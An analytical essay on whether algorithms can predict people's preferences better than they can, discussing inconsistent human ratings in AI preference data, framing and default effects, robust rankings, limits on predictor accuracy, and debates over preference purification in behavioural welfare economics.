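The strictest comparison leaves 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt, with an average difference of 35 points. One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they could think of no preference someone might hold about, for example, a routine greeting. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether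 Kanye West is a good role model; a reader could find the reply balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one like a real but unsettled view.

The researchers studied only 44 cases and chose them because they were inconsistent, so the sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also relied on judging whether anyone could have a preference about the content, so it is not surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk were classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same to an observer.

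PluriHarms provides a cleaner test of wording, using three pairs of requests in which both versions asked for much the same thing or were equally harmless. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical terms. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, the average ratings were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22 per cent of people rated the two requests more than 30 points apart. An algorithm could therefore predict the group's average well under either wording and still be badly wrong about individuals.

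### Careless raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the raters' inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and it varies with the wording and content of the items. Among the three equivalent pairs, only 5 per cent of people gave scores more than 30 points apart for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24 per cent for the reactor pair. Age, politics, education and personality also barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't simply screen out a careless type of person. These arguments are persuasive for the reactor but less so for the greeting, where somebody clicking quickly through a dull task would produce the same three scores.

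Inconsistency may also affect what a model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues report that when they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgement of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. They measure inconsistency differently, as how much a person's ratings vary among requests on the same theme, relative to how much they vary in general. People who were more consistent by this measure rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. But the measure counts someone who rates nearly every request on a theme 95 as consistent, and may count someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones as inconsistent.

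The 18.6 per cent also seems to combine two comparisons. In simulations with five raters per request, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half of raters took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Together, these are 18.7 per cent of the 150 requests in PluriHarms. If so, removing only the less consistent raters would change about 11 per cent of the verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting the ratings would produce a better model.

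### Orderings and amounts

People's answers are most likely to pass these tests when they have experience of what they are judging, or when everything they know about it favors the same answer. Examples include a food they have eaten often, a reply that is plainly better than another, or a political issue they don't have mixed feelings about. General descriptions of oneself, such as being cautious, also tend to stay the same over time. Answers fail most often when people have to put a price on something for the first time, trade one good quality against another, or score something that gives them no basis for a preference.

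A person's answers can be consistent on one kind of question and inconsistent on another about the same thing. In four other pairs of requests from PluriHarms, the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. People rated that request more than 15 points less harmful than the other in only 7.9 per cent of cases, whereas their ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases. The comparison is rough because the pairs concerned different subjects, but it fits the study of deaths, in which the ranking was steadier than the dollar figures. An algorithm trained on such ratings can probably learn which of two requests Ana considers worse more reliably than it can learn the score she would give either of them.

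Passing the tests doesn't prove that a preference existed before the first question, since people can repeat an answer they once made up. Nor does it prove that a rating measures what the researcher had in mind. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and someone who takes it to mean "comforting" may both pass all four tests. Even if an algorithm predicted both people's ratings perfectly, a developer who compared the ratings would conclude that the two disagree about which reply is more helpful, when they are answering different questions.

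## What a prediction can be true of when the answer depends on the question

An algorithm that matches every rater's scores predicts the scores correctly, however the raters understood the question. Whether it also predicts their preferences correctly depends on its target, meaning what a prediction must match to count as correct. If someone has a settled preference, the choice of target hardly matters, because every equivalent way of asking gives the same ranking. Otherwise, a prediction can match one target but not another.

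An answer depends on four things:

answer = f(p, X, w, t)

Here p is the person and X is the set of options. The way of asking, w, includes the response mode, the wording, the default and any number on the screen. The occasion, t, includes the person's mood and whatever comes to mind. Procedure invariance and description invariance both concern changes in w.

Suppose Ana has to choose between two electricity tariffs. Tariff A has a fixed price, and the price of tariff B varies over the day. Her supplier could ask her in four ways.

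| Way of asking | Ana's answer |
|---|---|
| Choose from a list with A at the top | A |
| Choose from a list with B at the top | A |
| Name the monthly fee at which B would be as good as A | A (she names less than B really costs) |
| Get B unless she fills in a form | B (she leaves the form blank) |

Assume for now that she would repeat each answer if the supplier asked the same way again. A prediction about her could then match at least three things.

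The single answer is her reply to one question asked in one stated way. The table contains four such facts, and a forecast that names the way of asking is plainly true or false. The spread of answers is the share of her replies that favour each option across many ways of asking. If each way counts equally, A has 75 per cent. The robust ranking places one option above another only if she favours it under every acceptable way of asking. If all four ways are acceptable, Ana has no robust ranking of the tariffs, so an algorithm that outputs "A above B" is wrong, and so is one that outputs "B above A". (Some economists would add a purified preference, the one she would supposedly show without errors of reasoning and attention.)

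### Weights for the spread of answers

The figure of 75 per cent comes from counting each way of asking once, and other weightings give different figures even though Ana's behaviour stays the same. If half of the customers in Ana's position face the default and the rest divide evenly among the other three ways, weighting each way by its share of customers gives A 50 per cent. If the supplier prints its default form in four colours and counts each colour as a separate way of asking, A wins in three cases out of seven, or 43 per cent.

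In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Bernheim and Rangel raise two problems for the rule that one should go by whatever a person usually chooses. They argue that one cannot simply count situations, because anyone can multiply trivial variations of a situation. They add that people may choose best in a rare situation, for example if they misunderstand the options unless someone explains them in a particular way.

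A supplier that wants to predict how often tariff A will be chosen should weight each way of asking by how often it will use that way. Someone who wants the 75 per cent to measure how much Ana favours A has no comparable basis for choosing the weights.

Quite different people can also choose A equally often. Ana always picks A in three situations and never in a fourth. Ben wavers and picks A three times in four, however he is asked. Cleo has no view and picks whatever is listed first, which is A on three lists out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A in 75 per cent of contexts can count as a weak preference, and that developers can reasonably train a model on it. But they want to distinguish such a preference from non-attitudes and from variation that follows surface features such as wording and order. By their standard, the 75 per cent figure suits Ben best, while Cleo's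 figure reflects only how often A was listed first.

### A ranking that no acceptable question overturns

Bernheim and Rangel wanted to judge what is better for people whose choices conflict, without guessing at what those people really want. They pair each set of options X with an "ancillary condition" d, such as a default, an order or an anchor. This is a feature that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not count as part of the options. C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose in that situation. Their relation, written P*, is

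x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every acceptable (X, d) in which x and y are both available.

Under this relation, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Any conflict between choices leaves the pair unranked. Ana ends up with B under the default although A is available, so A does not rank above B. Her other answers include choosing A when B is available, so B does not rank above A either.

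Such a ranking cannot be circular. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, and someone offered Ana all three at once. The ranking would rule out y because x is available, z because y is, and x because z is. But she has to choose something, so the circle is impossible, and nobody can use the ranking as a money pump. The ranking also never places an available option above one that she chose in an acceptable situation. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other ranking with this property leaves more pairs unranked.

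Even so, P* may leave many options unranked. Suppose Ana would pay up to $15 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number and up to $40 after seeing a high one. P* then ranks the bottle above $10 and below $50, but doesn't rank it against any sum between $15 and $40. If anchors move her price only from $24 to $27, as the weaker results in later experiments suggest, the unranked range shrinks to $3. Bernheim and Rangel show that, in general, their ranking approaches the ordinary one as the inconsistencies become small.

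Requiring "never" is also strict when answers are partly random. If Ana prefers A but clicks the wrong option 2 per cent of the time, there is an 87 per cent chance that she slips at least once in 100 answers, and a single slip removes the ranking. One could instead require that she choose A at least 95 per cent of the time under each way of asking, but then somebody has to pick the threshold.

### What one answer per person can show

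To find Ana's robust ranking directly, a researcher would have to ask her in every acceptable way, and her early answers might influence the later ones. Most real records hold only one answer per person. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what can be learned about a group from such records.

Suppose that 70 per cent of people choose A under a frame that favours A, such as a default, and 40 per cent choose A under a frame that favours B. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

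- The frame changes what some people choose, but not what they prefer.
- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as when researchers assign frames at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody chooses A only when the frame favours B.

On these assumptions, only people with a consistent choice go against the frame. The 40 per cent who choose A under the frame that favours B would therefore choose A under either frame, and the 30 per cent who choose B under the frame that favours A would choose B under either. The remaining 30 per cent follow the frame. Of the consistent 70 per cent, 57 per cent (40 out of 70) prefer A.

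If some people defy the frame, the estimate moves towards one half. Suppose 10 per cent of people always choose whatever the frame does not favour, 30 per cent always choose A, 20 per cent always choose B and 40 per cent follow the frame. The two observed figures are again 70 and 40 per cent, but 60 per cent of the consistent people prefer A, while the method estimates 57. The assumption that consistent choosers choose what they prefer can also fail. Someone who puts off saving whatever the default is may regret it, but the method counts them as preferring not to save.

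Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American firm that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in April 1998. When employees had to sign up, 49.1 per cent joined. When they had to opt out, 85.9 per cent stayed in. So 63.2 per cent were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice either way, and 77.7 per cent of these preferred to be in the plan. The data do not show which employees were consistent. Of those in the plan under automatic enrolment, 43 per cent (36.8 out of 85.9) would not have joined if they had needed to sign up, and their records look the same as the other members'.

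Any estimate of what the inconsistent employees prefer depends on further assumptions. If they resemble consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, about 71 per cent of them prefer the plan. If people follow the default when they have little at stake, the figure is about 56 per cent. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no relevant preferences can estimate preferences for the consistent group alone. That is the right approach if the target is the robust ranking, because the other employees have no such ranking to estimate.

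### How accurate a predictor can be

The method for frames deals with choices between two options. For ratings, the same problem limits a predictor's accuracy. Suppose many people rate tariff A from 0 to 100 on many occasions, with the question asked in many ways, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their variance is 100. Suppose also that 50 per cent of the variance comes from people's stable tastes, 30 per cent from the way of asking and 20 per cent from chance, and that the three influences are independent.

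| What the algorithm knows | Highest share of variance explained | Highest correlation with answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's taste and the way of asking | 80% | 0.89 | 4.5 points |
| The person's taste only | 50% | 0.71 | 7.1 points |

The correlations are the square roots of 0.8 and 0.5, and the errors are the square roots of the remaining variances, 20 and 50. More data about Ana's taste cannot help the algorithm in the bottom row explain more than 50 per cent of the variance; that would take information about how someone will ask her.

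Knowing how a question was asked helps the algorithm only if it has learned how that affects the answer. If a wording raises everyone's rating by the same amount, the algorithm can learn this from other people's answers. If the wording raises Ana's rating and lowers Ben's, the algorithm needs answers from Ana and Ben, or from people who react as they do.

Researchers estimate such ceilings from how closely people's answers agree. *VIPBench* (2026), which tests how well models reproduce human judgments of whether two recordings have the same speaker, randomly splits its listeners into two halves and compares their judgments. The resulting reliability, 0.705, is the highest share of variance that a model can explain, because the rest is chance variation between listeners. For correlations, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, a rule that *Non-identifiability of Explanations from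 Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies to ratings of how authentic images look.

The usual way to check how consistent one person's answers are is to ask again later. This can set the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy too low, since people sometimes really change their minds. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, therefore treats human reliability over time as a lower bound. It also asks its simulated people reworded questions, because repeating the same question would test only one way of asking. Asking people the same question again can also set the ceiling too high, if they remember what they said.

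A test that uses only one wording can overstate a predictor's accuracy. If the way of asking in the example shifts everyone's rating equally, it adds no variation among people who see the same wording. Taste then accounts for 50 of the remaining 70 units of variance, or 71 per cent. An algorithm that uses only people's tastes could explain up to 71 per cent of the variance in the test, but only 50 per cent once the wording varies.

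By the same arithmetic, an algorithm can predict a person's next answer better than their own earlier answer does. Copying Ana's last rating to forecast her next one under the same wording gives a typical error of 6.3 points, because chance affects both ratings. An algorithm that has averaged out the chance could reduce that error to 4.5 points. If the two ratings come from unrelated ways of asking, copying gives an error of 10 points, no better than guessing the overall average for everyone.

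### What it means to know better than the person

Once Ana has answered a question, nobody can know that single answer better than she does. An algorithm can beat her only at forecasting it, and people are often poor at forecasting their own answers. Loewenstein and Adler's *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes* (1995) reports two experiments in which people who did not yet have an object underestimated how much they would value it once they did. In the experiment in Chakraborty and Kendall's *Noisy Foresight* (2022), people had to reason only about their own future actions. They systematically failed to account for their later choices, even after repeated experience, according to the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026).

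Outsiders can sometimes predict a person's behavior better than that person can. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews studies in which people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, while observers gave longer estimates and drew more on past experience. But observers can also be too optimistic. The paper itself finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals.

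Predicting a choice doesn't require a stored preference. An algorithm trained on the records of the mug experiment could forecast that Ana will ask about $7 for a mug once she owns it, even if she had no price in mind beforehand. Ana herself would probably guess less, going by Loewenstein and Adler's result. The algorithm has learned how people respond to owning a mug, much as a doctor knows that a tap below the kneecap will make a patient's leg kick, although the patient has no plan to kick.

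*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests whether an AI predicts people's choices better from their past choices or from their written instructions. In the experiment, 267 American adults chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, received a person's 13 choices, and another received the instructions. The participants then made 13 new choices. Claude predicted 74 per cent of them from the past choices and 71 per cent from the instructions. It needed only two past choices to predict as well as it did from the instructions.

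Prompts that an AI wrote for the same task performed about as well as the choice data, so instructions could in principle work as well as past choices. People's difficulty therefore seems to lie largely in putting their preferences into words. They also picked the more accurate copy no more often than chance. Past choices had the largest advantage over people's own descriptions among those who often violated the standard theory's independence axiom, as many do in Allais's problems.

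If the target is the spread of Ana's answers, an algorithm can be more accurate than she is, even after she has answered everything. She may remember picking A from two lists, forget the form she left blank, and conclude that she always picks A. An algorithm with all four records would give the correct figure, 75 per cent. But Ana could accept every record and still reject how they are weighted, because she thinks a form she ignored should not count. Better data would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what to measure.

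If Ana has a robust ranking, she will report it under every acceptable way of asking, so an algorithm can only predict her answer before she gives it, as it might with liquorice. If she has none, the algorithm's output may be more accurate than her own report. After choosing A from a list, she may sincerely believe that she prefers it and give good reasons, as people did for photographs they had turned down. An algorithm that also had data on how she responds to the default could correctly output "no ranking" instead of naming a preference.

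The claim that an algorithm knows people's preferences better than they do sounds like a claim about rankings that stay the same however people are asked, but the evidence for it is usually forecasts of single answers. If an algorithm predicts 74 per cent of new choices correctly, that is good evidence that it has learned how people choose, and it may be useful to them. But the success rate does not show how many of those choices would stay the same if the questions were asked differently.

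### Describing the options more finely

One way to defend Ana's consistency is to deny that she faced the same options twice. On this view, "tariff B when it is the default" and "tariff B from a list" are different options, so she can prefer A to one and not to the other without contradicting herself. Each of these preferences would then be a fact about her that an algorithm could get right or wrong.

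Sometimes people choose differently because circumstances change what the options are worth to them. Goldin and Reck mention someone who chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer. The season affects how much each is worth having, so the reversal should not be called a framing effect. For such cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would still be there if someone else did the choosing. A car's red color would be, but the experience of choosing for oneself would not.

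If an option's description includes every feature of the situation, they argue, each option occurs in only one decision, and past choices give little guidance about other decisions. Ten yes-or-no features would yield 1,024 versions of tariff A, and Ana has answered in only four situations. The problem is worse when an algorithm chooses for her, because "tariff A chosen by Ana" and "tariff A chosen by an algorithm" would be different options. None of her own choices would then show whether she prefers what the algorithm picked. To apply her past choices to a new situation, one has to assume that some features do not matter, and grouping situations this way can make her choices inconsistent again.

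Patterns in behavior can carry over from one situation to the next even when preferences do not. An algorithm with data on thousands of people who ignored forms can predict that Ana will ignore the next one. But it relies on regularities in how people respond to forms, so it is again predicting a single answer rather than a preference.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Reply to Hausman* (2023) that the level of detail at which someone's choices look consistent may not be a level at which preferences describe their mind. Ana may care about predictable bills, but it would be odd to say she has an attitude to tariff B as the default on a blue form. Thoma recommends describing preferences at whatever level of detail captures people's choices, then asking separately which states of mind explain the pattern. For her, a finely described preference is a summary of behaviour. That may be what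 a forecaster needs, but it doesn't support the idea that an algorithm has found something in Ana's mind that she had missed.

### Who decides which ways of asking are acceptable

A robust ranking depends on the list of acceptable ways of asking, which somebody has to draw up. Removing a way of asking from the list can create a robust ranking but never destroy one. Ana ranks A above B if the list excludes the default, and B above A if the default is the only item on it.

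Some exclusions are easy to defend. Bernheim and Rangel propose dropping situations in which the person misperceives what is on offer. For example, someone might choose x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing and the room is too dark to read it. Bernheim and Rangel would go by the choice of x. To identify such cases, they would accept evidence from psychology or neuroscience, or simpler evidence such as a test showing that the person had missed a crucial fact. This covers misunderstandings, but it doesn't help when two clear and accurate wordings lead to different answers.

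Ana could decide for herself which way of asking should count. But her decision would itself be an answer to a question, and Bernheim and Rangel doubt that it should settle the matter. They consider someone who chooses x over y on the day itself and y over x the day before. Any decision about which choice should count has to be made beforehand, so it shares the viewpoint of one of the choices it is supposed to judge. Asking the person whether that decision should be final raises the same problem, and there is no obvious place to stop. Ana's view could still be a reason to prefer one way of asking, especially if the alternative is to let her supplier choose, but it is not a neutral way to decide.

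Companies often have a stake in the result. In an example that Goldin and Reck use, 40 per cent of customers let an internet company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent do when they have to opt out. If both ways of asking are acceptable, the four assumptions imply that 75 per cent of customers have a robust ranking, and that 53 per cent of these prefer to share their data. If the company accepts only its own opt-out form, every customer counts as having a ranking, because nobody can be inconsistent when there is only one question, and 65 per cent seem to prefer sharing. A company could therefore make all its customers appear to have preferences by accepting only one way of asking.

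An AI assistant that talks with people before it predicts what they want is in a similar position. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if preferences form during interaction, the system helps generate the signals it is supposed to satisfy.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest that when people dispute whether a situation should count, they check which conclusions change if they leave it out. For Ana, the conclusion depends on whether the default situation counts. Her supplier may argue that leaving the form blank was a choice, since she was free to fill it in, and a consumer group may answer that she never opened the envelope. They could find out whether she opened it. If she did, read both tariffs carefully and still left the form blank, there is a good case for counting that choice, and then she has no ranking for an algorithm to predict.

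## Whether a corrected preference lies behind inconsistent answers

Even if Ana has no robust ranking of the two tariffs, many economists would say she still has a true preference and that some of her answers misreport it. If this purified preference exists, an algorithm could be right about it while Ana is wrong, because the errors that distort her answers may also distort what she believes about herself.

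### Subtracting the errors

Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what is good for people whose choices conflict. The field's best-known text is *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend arranging choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". For example, a cafeteria might put fruit where customers see it first. The customers' choices can't show whether this makes them better off, because the choices depend on the arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein therefore appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

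To calculate a corrected preference, a researcher needs a model of the errors. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed one in 2001 for professionals who have to decide for a client from inconsistent answers. They fit prospect theory to the answers, then remove the extra weight on losses and the distorted weights on probabilities, which they regard as bias. What remains follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

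Suppose Ana turns down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, and her other answers show that a dollar lost counts twice as much for her as a dollar won. To her the bet is worth 75 − 100 = −25. A method that corrects her preference by counting losses at face value makes it worth 75 − 50 = 25, so her purified preference is to take the bet. An algorithm that output "take it" would then be right even though she has just refused, but only if her dislike of losing is an error. If she simply minds losing, the method has replaced her preference with a different one.

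### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that such methods treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, though they don't claim that economists believe this literally. They object that purification works only if error-free reasoning would give each person one ranking that holds in every context, and that nobody has explained what this reasoning is or why it would produce such a ranking.

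Infante and colleagues test the assumption that a corrected preference lies behind inconsistent choices on Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything that fruit would do for his health and exactly how much he would enjoy the cake. If some calculation could turn these facts into one correct choice, he could do it, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a calculation exists. SuperReasoner still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever food is displayed more prominently, and if no such calculation exists, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it.

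If a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. Joe never had that ranking, so an algorithm could not have found it by studying him.

A defender might identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that slow thinking evolved later and seems mainly to support fast thinking, so they see no obvious reason to expect it to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

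The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory, tried to correct himself in this way. He made the usual inconsistent choices in Allais's two problems, then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In each problem, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble one picks, so only the other 11 matter. Both problems then become a choice between a sure $500,000 and 10 chances in 11 of winning $2.5 million. Savage preferred the sure $500,000, so he reversed his choice in the second problem and wrote that he had corrected an error.

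Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that Savage had added a third inclination to the two that conflicted, and trusted it most. Someone else could trust their original choice in the second problem and reverse their choice in the first. Savage's reflections show that he could arrive at a consistent ranking, but not that he had one to begin with.

They do not object to a more modest version of purification, which they call regularisation. An economist who maps unemployment may have to assign a single address to someone with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where the person really lives. A doctor could likewise tidy a patient's answers into a consistent ranking to reach a decision. An algorithm that fits a consistent ranking to Ana's inconsistent answers may only be tidying them in this way.

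### A label that changes no forecast

Sugden (2015) argues in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* that psychologists can explain inconsistent choices without mentioning true preferences. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry. Hunger draws attention to how filling a Mars bar is, and that explains the choice. To say which snack a worker truly preferred, one would also need to know the correct amount of attention to give each feature. Giving every feature equal attention doesn't solve this, because someone first has to decide whether health and slimness count as one feature or two.

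Sugden makes the same objection to an economic model by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. In the model, a rational shopper values a bottle of wine at its quality minus its price, while a real shopper gives extra weight to whichever of the two stands out. Suppose Ana rates the quality of a $20 French wine at 32 and a $10 Austrian wine at 20.

| Weight on quality | Weight on price | French wine | Austrian wine | Ana buys |
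|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 10 | French |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | Austrian |
| 1.5 | 1 | 28 | 20 | French |

The model treats the equal weights as Ana's true values, which implies that she truly prefers the French wine. If it instead treated the weights in the middle row as her true values, she would truly prefer the Austrian wine, and the model would forecast exactly the same purchases. An algorithm could therefore predict everything Ana buys without any evidence of which wine she truly prefers.

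A defender can reply that purified preferences are meant to guide advice, not to explain choices. But then something other than the choices has to show which weights are correct.

### Joe in front of the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had endorsed preference purification with reservations, thought that ordinary facts about a person could support a claim about what that person would prefer. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then in Hausman's view we can say that he would rather have fruit, without supposing that an inner agent has weighed everything up.

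Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, answer that Joe may also care about small pleasures and being spontaneous. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman counts only the regret in front of the mirror. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self may not help, since his answer could depend on where he is when asked.

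Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that preference reversals leave no way to tell whether choosing or pricing is the unbiased method.

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, has since accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that Thaler and Sunstein's argument relies on an inner rational agent. He contrasts two kinds of mistake. In *Hamlet*, Queen Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine and did not want poison, so her own preferences show that she made a mistake. A borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a party and regrets it the next morning has no false belief to correct, because she knew what was in it and what it might do to her. She may feel that her preference the next morning is the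 authentic one, but Hausman points out that she could be wrong about that, and that policymakers are in no position to know.

He would still call the mousse a mistake, because two helpings are bad for most people like her. An algorithm might apply that health standard better than she does, but it would then be predicting what is good for her, as a doctor might, and not what she prefers.

### More than one way to be consistent

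One can also define purified preferences without any claim about how the mind works. Joe's purified preferences are then the ones he would have if everything he wants, intends and believes were changed as little as possible to make it all consistent. If he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is up to him, consistency requires him to intend to choose the fruit. If he intends to take the cake, replacing that one intention makes him consistent.

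Joe could also remove the inconsistency with one change by dropping his intention to stay healthy. A defender can break the tie with other evidence, such as the fact that good health usually makes people's lives better. That may be a sound way to advise Joe, but an algorithm that used it would again be relying on what is good for people. The definition also requires Joe's other attitudes to stay the same while his choice varies. That is plausible for cake, but less so for something like a ban on cars in a city centre, which might change how much residents value quiet or speed.

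In an example from Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, someone who is looking for a flat compares three.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She prefers D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is larger still and closer to nature. She prefers C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. These preferences form a cycle, and reversing any one of them would break it. Depending on which one is reversed, her ranking from best to worst would be C, E, D; D, C, E; or E, D, C, so a different flat would come first each time.

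Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires a person to have a precise and consistent preference ranking. It doesn't follow that the person already has one for an economist to measure. The requirement doesn't specify which ranking to adopt, and the person's existing desires may not determine one either.

Vague desires cause the same problem. Someone may want a tasteful flat, for example. Replacing one ornate golden door handle won't make a tasteless flat tasteful, though replacing enough such things will. The standard theory requires her to draw a line somewhere, but there may be no fact about where it lies until she does. An algorithm could still forecast where she will draw it, but it would be forecasting a future answer.

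A true preference may itself depend on context. Joe's might be for whichever is at the front, in which case an algorithm that output "cake" without mentioning the display would describe his preference incompletely. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists who accept this possibility can still use true preferences as a standard, but they have to find out why a particular choice varies with context, because the cause determines whether they may correct it. There is a case for correction if Joe took the cake because a pillar hid the fruit, but there may be nothing to correct if he saw both and chose the cake because it was at the front.

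### Content with either health plan

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares the least controversial nudges to a GPS device, which finds the route better than the driver can but lets the driver choose the destination. In the same sense, an algorithm could identify Mary's preferences better than she can, provided she has a goal.

In one of Sunstein's examples, the chooser seems to have no corrected preference. Mary's default health plan is Bronze, which is cheaper than the alternatives but covers less and has a higher deductible. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, her default is the more expensive and more generous Gold plan, and she prefers that one and doesn't want to switch either. Sunstein accepts that he cannot use her own judgment to choose between the two defaults, although he could still use it to rule out a plan she disliked.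 To choose, he would look directly at her welfare or at what well-informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

Robert Sugden replied in the same journal with *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), which uses another of Sunstein's examples, a patient called Thomas. A doctor persuades Thomas to have an operation by stressing what he could lose without it, and in a parallel world persuades him to refuse by stressing what he could lose by having it. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be happy either way. Sugden objects that shortly before the operation Thomas might read a website that stresses the opposite, and wish he had decided differently. The doctor has changed only the context, which may change again, and has not given Thomas a lasting new preference. Mary, too, might be happy with Bronze only until a colleague tells her about a hospital bill.

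Sugden concludes that Sunstein needs a true preference to choose between such judgments. To see whether full information and careful thought would reveal such a preference in Mary's case, suppose the plans cover the same care, a good year brings no medical bills, and a bad year brings bills that reach the limit on what she has to pay.

| | Bronze | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | $3,000 | $5,400 |
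| Most she pays towards bills | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Total in a good year | $3,000 | $5,400 |
| Total in a bad year | $9,000 | $6,400 |
| Average, if 30% of years are bad | $4,800 | $5,700 |

With full information, Mary knows every figure in the table. Gold costs her $900 more a year on average but $2,600 less in a bad year. Whether Gold is worth it depends on how much she minds risk. If she has a settled attitude to risk, careful thought should lead her to one plan, and an algorithm could predict which one before she decides. But different measures of a person's attitude to risk often disagree. Thinking harder may not help either, because she has a reason to choose Bronze, which saves her $2,400 in seven years out of ten, and a reason to choose Gold, which saves her $2,600 in the other three.

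With different odds, information could settle the question. If 60 per cent of years are bad, Gold costs $6,000 on average and Bronze $6,600, so Gold is cheaper and safer. Suppose Mary chose Bronze because she thought only 10 per cent of years would be bad, which would make Bronze $1,900 cheaper on average. If she wants low costs and dislikes risk, her choice was a mistake by her own standards, and an algorithm that knew more about her health could have known she would prefer Gold.

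At 30 per cent, Sunstein's other suggestion doesn't reveal a true preference either. If most well-informed people actively choose Gold, that is a fact about them, not about Mary. Even a correct forecast that she would do the same shows only how she would answer when asked in one particular way. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, proposes relying on "confirmed choices", those that people say, at the time the policy is evaluated, they would want to repeat. But Mary would presumably confirm Bronze in one world and Gold in the other.

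### When there is an error to correct

Some energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to buy from the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this can reasonably be called a mistake, since it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. The customer has miscalculated, and an algorithm that does the sum correctly can identify the tariff they would prefer.

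If a tariff that varies over the day were cheaper every month and Ana cared only about the bill, choosing the fixed price would be a mistake. But if it is cheaper on average and more expensive in some months, she, like Mary, would have to weigh a lower average cost against a more predictable one.

Lapses of self-control can also be errors by a person's own standards. Sunstein gives the example of Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started but has been unable to quit. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets finally make him stop, and he is glad. He wanted to quit both before and after he saw them. Sugden accepts that nudges make such people better off by their own judgment, but doubts that there are many of them. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said they did. Sugden replies that a question about any issue at all is very easy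 to say yes to, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers offered a button that temporarily locks gamblers out of their accounts. Customers used it about 3,000 times a week, or roughly once a week for every 900 customers.

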